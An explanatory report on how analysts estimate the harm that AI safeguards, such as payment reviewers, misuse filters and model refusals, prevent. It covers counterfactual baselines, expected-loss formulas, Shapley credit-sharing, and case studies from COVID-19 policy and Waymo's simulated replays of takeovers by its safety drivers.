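# Estimating the harm from AI incidents that were prevented

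## What it means to estimate a prevented incident

Estimating the harm from a prevented AI incident means putting a figure on the damage an AI system would have caused if nothing had stopped it. This report uses "governance mechanism", or "mechanism", for any rule, test, review, safeguard or oversight step meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Examples include a law against some use of AI, a test before release, a filter on a chatbot's answers, and an employee who approves each payment. Governments and companies spend money on these mechanisms and accept delays, and they want to know how much harm the mechanisms prevent. Because that harm never happened, an analyst has to describe what would have happened without the mechanism, then estimate how likely it was and how bad it would have been.

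Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software, pay its suppliers. The agent draws up an order to send $40,000 to a bank account that does not match the supplier's records. The employee who reviews large orders blocks it. At the end of the quarter, the finance director asks what the block was worth. Firms are now setting up this kind of payment review. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), a trade-press article from PYMNTS, warns that an agent with access to email, procurement and payment systems can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity".

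The harm prevented probably differs from the $40,000 in the payment order. The supplier may have changed banks, in which case the order was genuine and the block only delayed the payment. If the order was fraudulent, the firm's bank might have caught it an hour later, or the firm might have paid and then recovered half. The harm could also have exceeded $40,000 if the thief, having succeeded once, would have tried again.

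### The outcome nobody observes

Better records cannot settle the question, because only one of the two outcomes happens. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) states this problem formally. Let u be a single unit, such as a patient, a machine or a payment order. Let Y<sub>t</sub>(u) be the result if the unit receives some treatment t, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) the result if it receives the alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u). Nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In the payment case, t is review, c is no review and Y is the money lost. The firm knows that Y<sub>t</sub> was zero. The harm avoided is Y<sub>c</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>, and Y<sub>c</sub> is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened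 had something been different.

Holland described two ways around the problem. The first, which he called the scientific solution, assumes that different units behave alike, or that one unit behaves the same way at different times. The firm might send an identical order through a copy of its payment system that has no reviewer, and assume that the real system would have done the same. The second, the statistical solution, estimates an average effect across many units instead of the effect on one. The firm might exempt a random tenth of its orders from review and compare their average losses with those of the reviewed orders. That would show how much loss review prevents per order on average, but not how much this particular block prevented. Few firms would run the experiment on large orders, and nobody should run it where the feared harm is a death or an attack on a power grid. Both solutions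 rest on assumptions that Holland described as untestable.

He also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. An analyst therefore can't say what the review was worth without stating a baseline scenario, a description of the world without the mechanism. The answer depends heavily on whether the baseline is, for example, no review at all or a cheaper automatic check.

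### Which stopped events count

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual from potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and the definitions cover agents, so the $40,000 order was a hazard that would have been an incident had the money been stolen.

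A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) classify them as incidents, in line with usage in safety science. They also note that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Anyone comparing incident totals from two databases should check which convention each follows.

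A prevented incident is a harmful event that would have happened, or probably would have, without the mechanism, so neither term means the same thing. If a fraudulent order fails because the thief mistyped an account number, that is a near miss, because luck prevented the harm. If the reviewer blocks an order that the bank would have rejected anyway, the reviewer prevented nothing, although the block appears in the log. Blocking a genuine invoice is a false alarm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, distinguishes failures from harms more generally, since other controls may contain a failure before it reaches anyone, and harm can also arise without a technical failure, through misuse or through a system working as intended.

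Some prevented incidents leave no trace. If a would-be thief gives up after learning that a person reviews every large order, there is no blocked order or near miss to count.

### Two formulas

An analyst who has a list of stopped events can value them one at a time:

value = Σ q × c

Here q is the chance that a stopped event would have caused harm without the mechanism, and c is the consequence value, the size of that harm in money, lives or another stated unit. The product q × c is the probability-weighted value, or expected loss, and Σ means adding up the products for all the events. Suppose the reviewer blocked three orders in the quarter.

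| Blocked order | Amount | q | c | q × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bank account | $40,000 | 0.9 | $30,000 | $27,000 |
| Duplicate invoice | $12,000 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Genuine invoice, blocked by mistake | $25,000 | 0 | none | $0 |
| Total | $77,000 | | | $28,000 |

For the altered account, c is below the amount of the order because the firm expects it would have recovered a quarter of the money. For the duplicate, the supplier would have returned the payment, and the firm would have lost only staff time. Even with every log entry correct, a manager who reported "$77,000 of bad payments stopped" would have overstated the value by a factor of almost three.

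Srivastava expresses expected loss as the product of three quantities: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm after the controls have acted, and the average severity of that harm. Once a faulty order is on the reviewer's screen, the failure has already happened, so we don't need to estimate its probability. The quantity q is therefore the probability that the failure would have led to harm without this reviewer but with every other control still in place.

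The list of stopped events is no help with deterred thieves, or with a mechanism such as a ban that works before any event begins. For these the analyst values the risk as a whole:

value = p<sub>0</sub> × C<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> × C<sub>1</sub>

The first product is the expected loss without the mechanism, and the second is the expected loss with it. For example, suppose a firm without review faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a major fraud through its agent, costing $500,000. With review, the chance falls to 2 per cent, and the cost falls to $200,000 because somebody notices the fraud sooner. Review is then worth $50,000 − $4,000 = $46,000 a year. C needs two values because many mechanisms change the size of a harm as well as its probability. Using $500,000 for both would have given $40,000. The firm should not add the value of review to the value of its blocked orders for the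 same year, because a blocked order may be a fraud that the whole-risk estimate already includes.

Rates are easier to work with when harms are frequent and small. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI projects to fund, computes expected yearly loss as the number of actions, times the share that are unsafe attempts, times the share of those that the control does not contain, times the loss per escape. With 10,000 orders a year, one in a thousand unsafe, and $5,000 lost per escape, the expected loss without a control is $50,000. A control that contains 80 per cent of the unsafe attempts reduces the loss to $10,000, so the control is worth $40,000. The framework counts recovered funds as a reduction in the loss, never as containment, so that the analyst doesn't credit the same dollars twice. It also does the calculation separately for honest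 error and deliberate abuse, because abusers react to the control. An abuser who cares only about expected payoff stops trying once the chance of detection exceeds (G − T)/(G + C), where G is the gain from abuse, T is the payoff from honesty and C, in this formula, is the penalty. With a gain of $10,000, an honest payoff of $2,000 and a penalty of $30,000, that threshold is 20 per cent. If a new review raises the chance of detection from 10 to 30 per cent, these abusers stop trying, and a count of blocked orders would show no benefit because they leave no orders to block.

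### Before and after adoption

Estimating the harm a mechanism prevents means comparing the world with it to the world without it, and the analyst can observe only one of the two. Before a firm or a legislature adopts the mechanism, the analyst may have loss records from the world without it. The probability and cost of harm with the mechanism are then conditional forecasts, meaning that they assume a stated condition holds, in this case that the mechanism is adopted. After adoption, the analyst has records from the world with the mechanism, along with a log of whatever it stopped, and must conjecture what would have happened without it.

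Analysts can also use a hybrid approach, estimating how much of the loss from a real disaster a missing safeguard would have prevented. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) does this for Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated system sent out a large number of unintended orders in 2012. It multiplies a 0.98 probability of failure, a 0.15 probability that failure would lead to harm if a human had to approve unusual orders, and a severity of $500 million. The resulting expected loss is about $74 million, 83 per cent below the firm's actual loss. But the 0.15 is an assumption, and the expected loss is proportional to it, so a value of 0.30 would give $147 million.

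### Who asks, and why

Company boards and finance directors ask for this estimate before they expand what an AI system may do. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* uses the expected-loss sum as an extra check at that point, because a label such as "high risk" does not show whether a control is sufficient. The check cannot override the other safety requirements, and projected profit cannot offset a failure.

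Regulators ask about possible harm on a larger scale. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the European Commission must assess risk when it changes the list of high-risk uses, and that providers and deployers must do so when they classify their own systems and when they show that their safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. California's SB 53 concerns the most capable models and sets its threshold at events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

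AI developers need the estimates to decide whether a model is safe enough to release with its safeguards or needs more of them. Insurers need them to set terms. Wei and Heim list both evaluating safety measures and estimating risk for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports.

### Three things people call a range

Because so much of this is conjecture, a point estimate (a single number) conveys more confidence than the analyst can have. It is better to give a low and a high figure and explain what the range between them means, since the two figures could otherwise be read in three quite different ways.

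The ends of a range may be results under different assumptions. In the example above, review is worth $21,000 a year if the yearly chance of a major fraud without review is 5 per cent instead of 10, and $96,000 if it is 20 per cent. A range of $21,000 to $96,000 doesn't show how likely either assumption is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has a much larger range of this kind. It examines which release conditions would keep the added harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion, and recalculates that harm for assumed baselines of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1,000 billion a year.

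A probability interval is a stronger claim, such as a 90 per cent probability that the value lies between $10,000 and $150,000. To get one, the analyst needs a probability distribution for each input. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Malcolm Murray and colleagues that fits distributions to experts' estimates of each step in an attack. A computer then draws from these distributions many times to produce an interval for expected yearly damage. Any errors in the experts' judgement carry over into the interval.

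Logical bounds give less information about likelihood but are much harder to dispute. Suppose a blocked order for $10,000 would have caused a loss only if it passed the bank's check (probability 0.7) and nobody recovered the money (probability 0.6), and the analyst doesn't know how the two are related. The probability of both must be between 0.3 and 0.6, so the expected loss is between $3,000 and $6,000. Srivastava credits bounds of this type to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Most analysts would multiply the two probabilities, get 0.42, and report $4,200, which assumes that the two events are independent.

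The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates in the form "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes this template and finds no specific guidance on how to keep such estimates readable while still conveying the uncertainty. One developer could fill in the template with a probability interval and another with a pair of assumptions, and a regulator might not notice the difference.

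### No agreed method

The formulas are old and uncontroversial, but there is no agreed way to fill them in for AI. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in anything from the AI Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls practical risk modelling for AI "fragmented". In its account, some groups measure what models can do, others write structured arguments that a system is safe, and others quantify parts of a problem, but few connect a full account of how harm would come about to numbers for its likelihood and size. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reached a similar conclusion and listed quantitative evaluation of safeguards among the tasks that current practice cannot support.

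Prevented AI incidents are hard to estimate partly because general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify most of the ways a plant or an aircraft fails and assign each a probability. A firm that reviews thousands of similar payments also has a much easier task, because it can count cases. For rarer and larger harms, the evidence may get worse over time. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI spreads into ordinary criminal and military practice, records of attacks carried out without it will become hard to find, leaving no baseline for estimating what AI adds.

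## What would have happened without the mechanism

The estimate of harm prevented can vary severalfold depending on which baseline scenario an analyst picks, even though the log of blocked events stays the same. Suppose the misuse filter on a company's online AI model blocks 1,000 attempts to use the model for fraud in one year. If every attempt had gone ahead and cost its victim $2,000, the total loss would have been $2 million. Before crediting the filter with preventing that loss, the analyst has to answer four questions.

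| Question | Assumed answer | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| (Before any question) | | $2,000,000 |
| Would another safeguard have caught the event? | Banks would have stopped 40 per cent of the frauds | $1,200,000 |
| Would people have changed their behaviour anyway? | Growing caution among victims would have prevented a quarter of the remaining losses | $900,000 |
| Would a blocked attacker have used another model? | Half of the remaining losses happened anyway, through other models | $450,000 |
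| Did the mechanism cause losses of its own? | False alarms cost honest customers $200,000 | $250,000 |

These answers are invented, but none is extreme, and together they remove seven-eighths of the value. The filter's log can't settle any of them.

### Other safeguards

Without the filter, the banks' own fraud checks would still be in place, so the analyst needs to know what share of the blocked events those checks would have caught. The banks' record on frauds that got past the filter is a poor guide to this share, because the filter has already removed the easy cases. Suppose the filter is a human reviewer who stops 90 of 100 fraudulent payment orders, and the bank then stops four of the remaining ten. If the bank would also have stopped 40 per cent of the reviewer's 90, it would have caught 36, and the reviewer prevented 54 frauds. But the ten orders that fooled the reviewer were probably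 the best forgeries. If the bank would have stopped 80 per cent of the 90 cruder ones, the reviewer prevented only 18 frauds. The firm could find the actual share by asking the bank to run the blocked orders through its screening software without paying them.

The right baseline for comparison with the reviewer depends on the decision. If the board is choosing between a reviewer and an automatic check, the baseline is the automatic check. If an auditor wants to know how much review reduced last year's losses, the baseline is whatever the firm would most likely have done without a reviewer, perhaps setting a lower spending limit for its AI agent. It may be hard to establish afterwards what the firm would have done.

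### Changed behaviour and the European lockdowns

People often protect themselves from a danger before any rule requires it, so a baseline that leaves this out overstates how much harm the rule prevented. COVID-19 is the best-documented example because researchers published both their estimates of deaths averted and the assumptions behind them.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, calculated that lockdowns, school closures and other government measures in 11 countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million. They worked backwards from recorded deaths to infections, and from infections to the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Averaged across the countries, it started at about 3.8 and had fallen to 0.66 by early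 May. For the baseline, they simulated the epidemic with each country's reproduction number held at its starting level. The 3.1 million is the difference in deaths between that simulation and one with the measures.

The paper calls its baseline "illustrative only" and names two omissions. The baseline ignores that people would have cut their contacts without government orders, which pushes its estimate of deaths too high. It also ignores shortages of critical care, which would have raised the death rate, and this pushes the estimate too low. The first error is probably larger. Starting from 1,000 infections, a reproduction number of 3.8 leads to about 792,000 new infections in the fifth round of transmission, if immunity has not yet slowed the spread. If voluntary caution halved the reproduction number to 1.9, the fifth round would have about 25,000, or one thirty-second as many. The death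 rate would have had to rise many times over to offset a reduction that large.

The number soon circulated without the caveat. In an Imperial College London press release, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said it was clear that the measures had "saved about 3.1 million lives". *The coronavirus response*, an article about the use of epidemic models in the pandemic, cites a report that the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

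The main published criticism concerned how the model divided the reduction in transmission among the measures. *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2020) examined Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues had found that lockdown cut transmission by 81 per cent and that they could not separate the effects of the other measures. However, their model included a separate adjustment for each country to the effect of the last measure introduced, which was lockdown in ten countries and a ban on public events in Sweden. The model estimated that the ban cut the reproduction number by 71 per cent in Sweden and by less than 2 per cent in the other countries.

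Soltesz and colleagues suspected that the model was giving the most credit to whichever measure came last, so they reran the original code with slightly different definitions. Sweden moved high schools and universities online but kept primary schools open, which may or may not count as a school closure. It banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could mark the start of the ban. Each choice changed which measure came last, and each time the model assigned most of the fall in transmission to that measure. Soltesz and colleagues concluded that the measures had undoubtedly slowed the virus, but that nobody could reliably say how much each had contributed.

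Flaxman and five co-authors replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They granted that they could have stated the large Swedish adjustment more explicitly, and that data from a single country cannot separate the effects of the measures. But they argued that data from many countries together did show an effect of lockdown. Their estimates for lockdown stayed consistent when they left out one country at a time, and even their critics' simpler model gave a 76 per cent probability that lockdown was the most effective measure. They also simulated epidemics with a preset effect for each measure, and their model recovered those effects. They acknowledged that this did not rule out other explanations of the real data.

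They conceded that the dates of government orders could not fully explain Sweden's epidemic, because the country relied on voluntary distancing. Sweden's experience also bears on the 3.1 million, although the country had some rules and so does not show what happens with none. Its reproduction number fell below 1 without a lockdown, which makes it hard to believe that its neighbours' numbers would have stayed near 3.8 for two months.

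*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the treatment of voluntary behaviour matters. It applies different methods to the same data, from the 500 US counties with the most infections between March and August 2020. A model descended from that of Flaxman and colleagues, with no separate term for voluntary caution, estimated that school closures cut the reproduction number by 67 per cent. Another method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in places with a measure and subtracts the change in similar places without it, which cancels out anything happening everywhere at once. Under this method, school closures had no statistically significant effect. Stay-at-home orders reduced transmission by 7 per cent in one version and 17 per cent in another, though the uncertainty interval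 for the second estimate reached zero.

Location data from Google may explain why the methods disagree. Government measures alone explained 22 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed at home. Adding a daily trend common to all the counties raised that to 66 per cent, so people across the country were staying in at the same time whatever their state had ordered. But difference-in-differences can underestimate the effect of an order. Liu and colleagues note that an order in one state may alarm people in a neighbouring state, in which case the method subtracts part of the order's own effect.

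An AI regulator would face the same choice of method. Suppose a new rule requires some firms to confirm large payments by telephone before an AI agent sends them, and a widely reported fraud frightens the whole industry that same year. Incidents fall from 40 to 10 at the covered firms and from 40 to 20 at similar firms outside the rule. The estimated number of incidents the rule prevented is 30 using a before-and-after comparison, but 10 using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the fall of 20 at the other firms. The true figure may be above 10 if some of those other firms adopted telephone checks because they expected the rule to reach them next.

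### Two estimates for vaccines

Estimates of the deaths that COVID-19 vaccines averted differ even more. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated 14.4 million in one year using officially reported deaths, and 19.8 million using excess deaths, the number above what would be normal for the period. In *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved*, which *JAMA Health Forum* published in 2025, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024) estimated 2.5 million over almost four years.

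| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million (13.7–15.9) or 19.8 million (19.1–20.4) | 2.5 million (1.4–4.0) |
| Infections without vaccines | Simulated, using each country's actual transmission trend | 20 per cent of people before the Omicron variant, then everyone |
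| Protection against death | Varies by vaccine and variant | 75 per cent before Omicron, then 50 per cent |
| Whose lives count | Vaccinated people, and others whom vaccination kept from infection | Vaccinated people only |

Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied four quantities for each age group: the number of vaccinated people, the share who would have caught the virus without a vaccine, the share of infected people who die, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. About 275 million people in their sixties were vaccinated before any infection and before Omicron, a highly contagious variant, took over at the end of 2021. Multiplying that number by 0.20, 0.005 and 0.75 gives roughly 200,000 lives saved. Across all age groups, they estimate 1.1 million lives saved before Omicron, which is about the same period that Watson's estimates cover. Even Watson's lower estimate is about thirteen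 times as large, a wider gap than the one between the headline figures.

No single assumption explains the whole gap between the estimates. If everyone, rather than 20 per cent of people, would have caught the virus before Omicron, the 1.1 million would rise to 5.5 million. Indirect protection makes up 21 per cent of Watson's 19.8 million, and removing it still leaves 15.5 million. Watson's own two estimates differ by 5.4 million because one is based on reported deaths and the other on excess deaths. Much of the remaining gap must come from the fatality rate and vaccine effectiveness. Ioannidis and colleagues think that Watson's team set the fatality rate too high, especially for the elderly, and used effectiveness figures from the first months after vaccination, before protection had waned.

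Other estimates give some reason to doubt both Watson's figure and the much lower one from Ioannidis and colleagues, but they don't resolve the disagreement. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccination averted more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021, which is more than Ioannidis and colleagues estimate for the whole world before Omicron. CIDRAP's news report *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a study of 141 countries whose total is far below Watson's, even allowing for the shorter period.

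Readers could hardly have predicted such disagreement from the published ranges. Watson's two ranges do not overlap, although the same team produced both with the same model. Each reflects uncertainty about transmission and vaccine effectiveness, but not about which baseline and death records to use. Ioannidis and colleagues got their range of 1.4 to 4.0 million by changing one assumption at a time. Changing two at once widened it to between 1.0 and 6.0 million, and they wrote that changing more would widen it further.

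Watson and colleagues said that their results depended heavily on the no-vaccine baseline. They kept each country's transmission trend as it was, because they could not predict how governments and populations would have responded without vaccines. As a result, the largest benefits appear in countries that vaccinated quickly and then reopened. Without vaccines, many of those countries would probably have kept restrictions in place for longer, and fewer people would have died than in the baseline. Part of the vaccines' value would then be the additional months of normal life.

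Firms that trust a safeguard may give their AI agents more freedom. For example, a firm with a good monitoring system may let its agent make payments of up to $50,000, where it would otherwise have set the limit at $5,000. The right baseline then has no monitor and a $5,000 limit. It contains fewer large frauds than a baseline with a $50,000 limit, and part of the monitor's value is the extra work that the agent can do under the higher limit. An analyst who keeps the $50,000 limit in the baseline and also counts the value of the extra work is being inconsistent, because that baseline already includes the extra work.

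### Baselines from incident counts

Epidemiologists had death records, but analysts of AI incidents have mostly news reports, and comparing last year's count with this year's doesn't give a usable baseline. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A mechanism usually acts on the last of these.

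Suppose reported incidents rise from 100 to 150 in the year after a safeguard takes effect, while use of the system doubles. At the old rate there would have been 200 reports, so the safeguard may have prevented 50. Now suppose journalists also became more alert, and the share of incidents reported rose from 50 to 75 per cent. Then the true number of incidents was 200 in both years. Because use doubled, 400 would have been expected without the safeguard, so it may have prevented 200. Someone who looked only at the rise in reports could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had failed.

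Real counts can change far more than this. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news-based reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among US users. They counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Only 12 entries matched in 2025, of which six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites. The composites, one of which was based on a statement from OpenAI about its users, very likely account for most of the increase. Such a series is unsuitable for projecting what would have happened without a safeguard. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity covers more than a factor of 100.

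### Attackers who switch models

When a developer's model refuses to help with an attack, the user may turn to another model. The parameters of open-weight models are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these models and remove their safeguards. A user who does so may get as far with the attack as if the first model had helped, but later or at greater expense.

Let a be the chance that an attacker causes harm with the help of the model that refused, s the chance that the refused attacker switches to a substitute, b the chance of harm after switching, and n the chance of harm if the attacker carries on without AI. With c as the size of the harm, the value of the refusal is

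value = [a − s × b − (1 − s) × n] × c

Suppose an attacker who gets the model's help has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without a refusal, the expected loss is $100,000. Suppose also that 60 per cent of refused attackers switch to a substitute, which gives them an 8 per cent chance of success, and the rest carry on without one and have a 2 per cent chance. The expected loss is then $56,000, so the refusal is worth $44,000. If every attacker switches and the substitute works just as well, the refusal is worth nothing. Its value could even be negative, because the company that runs a hosted model can notice an account that keeps asking about the same target and warn somebody, but nobody is watching a model on the attacker's own computer.

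Delay can still prevent harm if defenders use the time. Suppose an attacker is certain to switch and will be just as capable afterwards, but needs six weeks to set up the open-weight model. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the target fixes the flaw in that time, the refusal prevents 30 per cent of the expected loss, or $30,000 out of $100,000. If nobody fixes the flaw, the refusal only delays the loss by six weeks. Added cost deters a different group, attackers with little to gain, such as someone who would have to spend $3,000 on computing to steal $2,000.

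The value of a refusal therefore depends on what other developers have released, and it can fall without any change in the model that refuses. An analyst should not reuse an estimate made before a capable open-weight model came out. Once people have downloaded such a model, no developer or government can reliably recall it, so the baseline for every later decision should include it.

### Losses the mechanism causes

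Most mechanisms also do some harm, which has to be subtracted from the harm they prevent to estimate what they are worth. False alarms are the easiest of these harms to count. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 payment orders, ten of them fraudulent, and stops nine of the ten. Each of the nine would have cost the firm $5,000, so the reviewer saves $45,000. The reviewer also wrongly holds up 2 per cent of the genuine orders. Because genuine orders outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to one, that is about 200 orders, and at $150 each in staff time and late fees, they cost the firm $30,000. The net saving is $15,000, before the reviewer's pay. If the bank would have caught three of the nine frauds anyway, the reviewer saves only $30,000 and the net saving is zero.

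The benefits lost to a delay need their own baseline, which is what people use in the meantime. Suppose a safety test holds back a new model for two months, and the model would have saved hospitals $1 million a month in clerical work. The hospitals probably go on using an older model during those months. If that one saves them $700,000 a month, the delay costs them $300,000 a month, or $600,000 in total, rather than the full $2 million.

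Analysts should also consider whether both honest users and attackers could find a substitute. Someone who is refused an answer by one chatbot can ask another, whether they have a harmless medical question or are planning an attack. This reduces both the harm done by refusing honest users and the harm prevented by refusing attackers. Advocates of strict filters may assume that only honest users find a substitute, and opponents may assume that only attackers do. The groups may differ somewhat, since an attacker may be more determined and an honest user may need only a simple answer, but analysts need evidence for the difference.

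A safeguard can also make people careless. Ioannidis and colleagues raise the possibility that vaccinated people, wrongly believing they could not pass on the virus, took more risks and spread it further. Staff who know that a reviewer checks every order may stop reading the invoices themselves. A tally of blocked orders misses the resulting losses, but a good comparison of the two worlds includes them because they appear in the actual world's records.

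Subtracting the losses from the benefits is not always acceptable. Ioannidis and colleagues put deaths from the recognised side effects of vaccines at roughly a hundredth of the deaths averted, but noted that some people would give more weight to a death that a vaccine causes than to one it prevents. The losses may also fall on people other than those who benefit. It is safer to report the harm prevented and the harm caused separately before giving a net figure, so that readers who weigh them differently can calculate their own.

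### Sharing credit between safeguards

When several safeguards cover the same danger, the harm each one prevents depends on which of the others the baseline includes. Suppose 100 harms would occur in a year with no safeguards, and two safeguards each independently stop 90 per cent of whatever reaches them. Together they let through 1 per cent, so they stop 99 harms.

If the firm removed safeguard A and kept B, harms would rise from one to ten, so by this measure A prevents nine. B also prevents nine, and the total is 18, although the pair prevents 99. If the analyst instead counts what each safeguard would prevent alone, each gets 90, and the total is 180, which is more than the 100 harms that would occur with neither safeguard. Two departments that each report 90 are correct about their own safeguard, but adding their figures would overstate the harm prevented.

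The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the total into shares that add up exactly. Each safeguard's share is the average amount it adds when the safeguards are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order. A adds 90 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its share is (90 + 9) / 2 = 49.5. B's share is the same, and the two add up to 99.

Each figure answers a different question:

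| Decision | Harms prevented |
|---|---|
| Install a safeguard where there is none | 90 |
| Add a second safeguard, or remove one of two | 9 |
| Keep or scrap the pair together | 99 |
| Divide credit or a shared bill between two departments | 49.5 each |

The wrong choice can be expensive. Suppose each harm costs $10,000 and each safeguard costs $200,000 a year. Both safeguards together prevent $990,000 of harm for $400,000, a net gain of $590,000. One alone prevents $900,000 for $200,000, a net gain of $700,000, so the firm should keep only one. A manager using Shapley shares would credit each safeguard with $495,000 of benefit against a cost of $200,000 and keep both, which gives up $110,000 of net gain. A manager who cancelled both because each adds only $90,000 to the other would give up the full $700,000.

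The figure of nine assumes that the two safeguards miss harms independently. The second adds nothing if both miss the same ten harms, and ten if they never miss the same one. It also helps when the first breaks down. If there is a 5 per cent chance that A stops working for the whole year, B is expected to prevent an additional 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 90, or about 13 harms.

The problem is hard to see in logs because the safeguards' separate counts add up to the total number of blocks. If requests pass through safeguard A and then B, A's log might show 90 blocks and B's nine. If the firm swaps the order, B's log shows the 90, although neither safeguard has changed. Researchers faced a related difficulty in estimating the effects of European governments' COVID-19 measures. Britain's lockdown and its ban on public events began together, and Flaxman and his co-authors reported in their reply that a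 large estimated effect for one necessarily meant a small effect for the other. Such data can support an estimate for the whole package but provide very little information about the effect of each measure.

Refusals by competing developers produce the opposite pattern. Suppose attackers can use either of two hosted models equally well, and no other model would help them. If only one developer refuses, the attackers use the other's model, and none of 100 harms is prevented. If both refuse, all 100 are prevented, but all 100 would return if either developer stopped refusing. Each developer's Shapley share is 50. However, a developer deciding whether to refuse while its competitor does not should count zero harms prevented, and two developers considering an agreement to refuse should count 100.

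Shapley shares also change when somebody adds another safeguard. Adding a third one like A and B raises the total only from 99 to 99.9 but reduces A's share from 49.5 to 33.3, so the shares are a poor measure of how well a team is doing its job. Calculating them also requires the number of harms prevented under every combination of safeguards. Ten safeguards have 1,024 combinations, and a firm will normally have observed only a few of them.

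## Estimating from single stopped events

After choosing a baseline, an analyst still has to estimate q for each stopped event, which is the chance that the event would have caused harm without the mechanism. In the payment example, the order to the altered bank account had a q of 0.9, but the reviewer's log doesn't provide that number. To estimate q, the analyst can rerun the event in a simulator without the mechanism, or list what else would have had to go wrong before anyone came to harm and estimate how likely that was. The best-documented examples come from self-driving cars and nuclear power.

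### Replaying the event

Waymo tests many of its self-driving cars with a trained operator in the driver's seat who can take over at any moment. If the operator takes over and there is no crash, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses simulation to answer that question. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

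The replay starts from the last moment before the takeover. Waymo's engineers gave the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with the recorded sensor readings, and let it drive a simulated car for the next few seconds. They used the version of the software that was in the car that day, because Waymo had used these same takeovers to improve later versions. They then compared the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road, and concluded there was no contact if the paths never overlapped.

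An overlap did not prove that there would have been a collision, because the other road users were reacting to the operator's driving. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the car and the recorded car behind hits it, though a real driver would probably have braked. Wherever paths overlapped, the engineers therefore replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions. If there was still contact, they graded its severity by what the car hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle.

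| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some risk of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| Some risk of injury, airbag deployed | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or critical injury possible | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The operators prevented 27 of the 47 contacts, or 57 per cent. Dividing 29 by 47 gives 62 per cent, which is too high because two of the 29 were real collisions. Those two would have been somewhat worse without the operator, and the study lists them by their simulated severity.

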